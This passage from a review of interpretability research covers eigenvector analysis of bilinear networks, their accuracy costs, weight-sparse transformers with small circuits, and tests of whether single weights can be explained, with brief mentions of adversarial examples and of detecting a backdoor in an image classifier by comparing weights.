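Pearce and colleagues report that keeping only a handful of the 512 eigenvectors for each digit lowers accuracy by 0.01%. In their earlier study, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept ten per digit, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. The leading eigenvectors were also fairly stable, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs.

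However, a single term can mislead when read alone, even if the split as a whole is exact. In the 2024 study, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The network didn't mistake 4s for 1s, probably because the top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image and cancels the effect.

How readable the pictures are depends on training. Without regularisation, the eigenvectors emphasised stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images made them look more like digits. Over five increasing noise levels, test accuracy was 97.6%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2%, so moderate noise improved both readability and accuracy. Weight decay hardly changed the leading eigenvectors but shrank the long tail of small eigenvalues, which leaves fewer to inspect. (The paper contradicts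 itself on whether noise shortens this tail as well. Its main text says so, but its appendix says that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors.)

To test their reading, Pearce and colleagues built adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a classifier err. Without any training or runs of the network, they computed a faint pattern that overlaps with one chosen eigenvector but none of the other leading ones, then added it to every image. A pattern for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same pattern with its pixels shuffled, and it made the network answer 3 more often. In a network trained without noise, a pattern confined to rarely used edge pixels also worked, so the stray pixels in the pictures of its eigenvectors were a real weakness.

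One of their experiments used a binary classifier from a public challenge to work out the secret rule behind a network's labels. The rule labeled an image "true" if it resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues computed $Q$ for the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs and found one large eigenvalue, 0.19, whose eigenvector showed the target image. The other eigenvalues were at most 0.04 in magnitude.

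The result is impressive, but the task suited the method because a squared match is large for both an image and its opposite, which is almost exactly the secret rule. The method also doesn't work on the network in the challenge, so they had to train their own bilinear network.

### What bilinear layers cost in accuracy and depth

The loss in performance is usually small. Many current language models use gated layers, which also multiply two weighted sums but first pass one of them through a nonlinear function. Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear and gated layers in language models of about 30 million parameters that were otherwise identical. After the same number of passes through the data, the error was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common gated design. SwiGLU needed 6% less training to match the bilinear model. With equal computing time, the errors were 1.337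 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports a similar gap for models with 500 million parameters. A variant that also replaced the softmax in attention needed about 4% more data to match the standard model, although the paper's estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better.

Image classifiers lost more accuracy in a test by Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. They trained bilinear and ReLU networks to recognise the digits in photographs of house numbers.

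| Layers | Bilinear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The bilinear networks made 13% to 16% more mistakes, although Dooms and colleagues call this near parity. A purely linear model reached only 23%, so the bilinear networks kept most of the benefit of a nonlinear network. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a modified layer and says it closes the gap with gated layers and keeps the readable weight structure.

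Depth is a bigger obstacle. Two bilinear layers multiply up to four inputs together, and three layers up to eight. For 784 pixels, a full table of eight-way products would have about $10^{23}$ entries. One can instead apply the eigenvector method layer by layer, starting from the output, but each eigenvector then has its own set of eigenvectors in the layer below. With 300 per set, two layers give 90,000 for each digit. Pearce and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this approach is unlikely to be useful by itself for very large models.

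Dooms and colleagues worked around this problem for a three-layer network. After they rewrote the layers in a more convenient form, about 90% of the weight in the first two involved the constant input, so these layers were almost linear. This let them trace each digit's leading pattern back to the pixels. They expect networks with more complex interactions between layers to be harder to interpret.

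In language models, it is also unclear which output to explain. For a binary classifier, the logit is the obvious choice, but for a language model's middle layer, Pearce and colleagues had to use an auxiliary network trained on data to extract meaningful features. One such feature promotes positive words after a negation such as "not". Two eigenvalues of its $Q$ stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, a pattern that indicates a product of two inputs, in this case a negation and a negative sentiment. The activity computed from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activity.

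Comparing weights can answer some questions about deep networks without reading any patterns. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare two bilinear networks through their weights, using a method whose result doesn't change when units are rescaled or reordered. They gave a classifier of house numbers a backdoor that made it label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images from before and after the backdoor was added missed the change, but comparing the weights detected it and traced it to the 9. The method needs no dataset, but it is equivalent to comparing outputs on random, normally distributed inputs, so the scale of the inputs still matters. It also needs a clean version of the network to compare against.

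### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, keep the usual nonlinear functions and remove connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the share they keep. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

These OpenAI researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. On each task, the model works as a binary classifier whose logit is the difference between two output scores. The researchers looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other component was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than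 those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks uses only nine weights. Near the start, one hidden unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark, then copies that mark's type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the full model and in dense models of similar ability, which makes the explanation much more convincing.

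The search for the smallest circuit uses examples of the task as well as the weights, and it can also go wrong. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then searched for a circuit that performs an absurd task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 components that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 components for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

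In another test, Drori ran the search repeatedly on sentences with one man and one woman. It often returned a circuit that failed completely when both people were the same sex, although the full model was right 81% of the time in those cases. Drori set the removed components to zero instead of to their averages, which may have made such errors more likely. The results are evidence against the search method, but they don't show whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile.

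### Does each remaining weight have an explanation?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task. They test one weight at a time.

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a large text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Ask a language model to write short rules in Python that describe those places, and keep the best of 100.
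3. Restore the weight only where the rule applies. This must undo at least 75% of the damage to the model's predictions.
4. Restore it only where the rule doesn't apply. This must undo at most 25%.

A rule may cover at most half of the text, because a rule that always applies would explain nothing. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model passed with the rule that the current word is "import" or "from".

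The pass rates depend heavily on how strict the test is. The last column counts only weights that pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

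Without new text, even the dense models seem to have explanations for more than a tenth of their weights, and almost all of these vanish in the strictest test. (The range of 12% to 31% in the paper's abstract matches none of the columns for the sparse models.)

Weights with larger effects on the model's error are easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the average error by at least 0.0001 pass the strict test. Dense models have very few such weights, and the sample from Pythia-70m contained none. Effects below a millionth are too small to separate from measurement noise. Part of the overall gap between sparse and dense models therefore arises because dense models spread their computation over many weights with small effects. But the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects.

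Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights need no explanation, so the great majority of a sparse model's parameters are interpretable. This is true but not very informative, because the nonzero weights, about 1% of the total, produce all of the model's behaviour, and most of them were not found to be interpretable.

Some failures may be due to the test itself. The rules can refer only to nearby words, and the choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models stayed in the same order. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit failed with a score of −0.98 when the rule could use only the current word, but passed with 0.83 when the rule could also use up to eight previous words (the pass mark was 0.75). Even a perfect rule would describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

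Sparse models need far more computing power than bilinear ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to read but less capable. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and capability, but keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, lists the same limits on size and computing power. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in small models.

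For a classifier with a few dozen inputs, the extra computing would hardly matter. Someone building a new classifier could train a logistic regression, a bilinear network and a ReLU network on the same data, and measure how much less accurate the two readable models are than the ReLU network.

### Classifiers already in use

Reading a bilinear network's weights doesn't explain a different network that a bank or hospital already uses. A bilinear network trained on the same data may be just as accurate and still rely on different inputs, as the models in the freight study did. Its eigenvectors therefore don't show why the bank's network rejected an applicant.

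An existing network can be converted by gradually flattening the nonlinear function in its gated layers into a straight line while training continues, which makes the layers bilinear. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The converted model had an error of 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that had the same extra training without the conversion. This result contradicts the claim in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) that getting a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. The converted model has new weights and makes somewhat different predictions, so an explanation based on its weights applies only if the owner uses it in place of the original.

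Gao and colleagues tried to link a readable model to an existing one by training a sparse model alongside a fixed dense model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In the sparse model, they found the component that stores the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a component that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers, and the researchers chose by hand which component to change.
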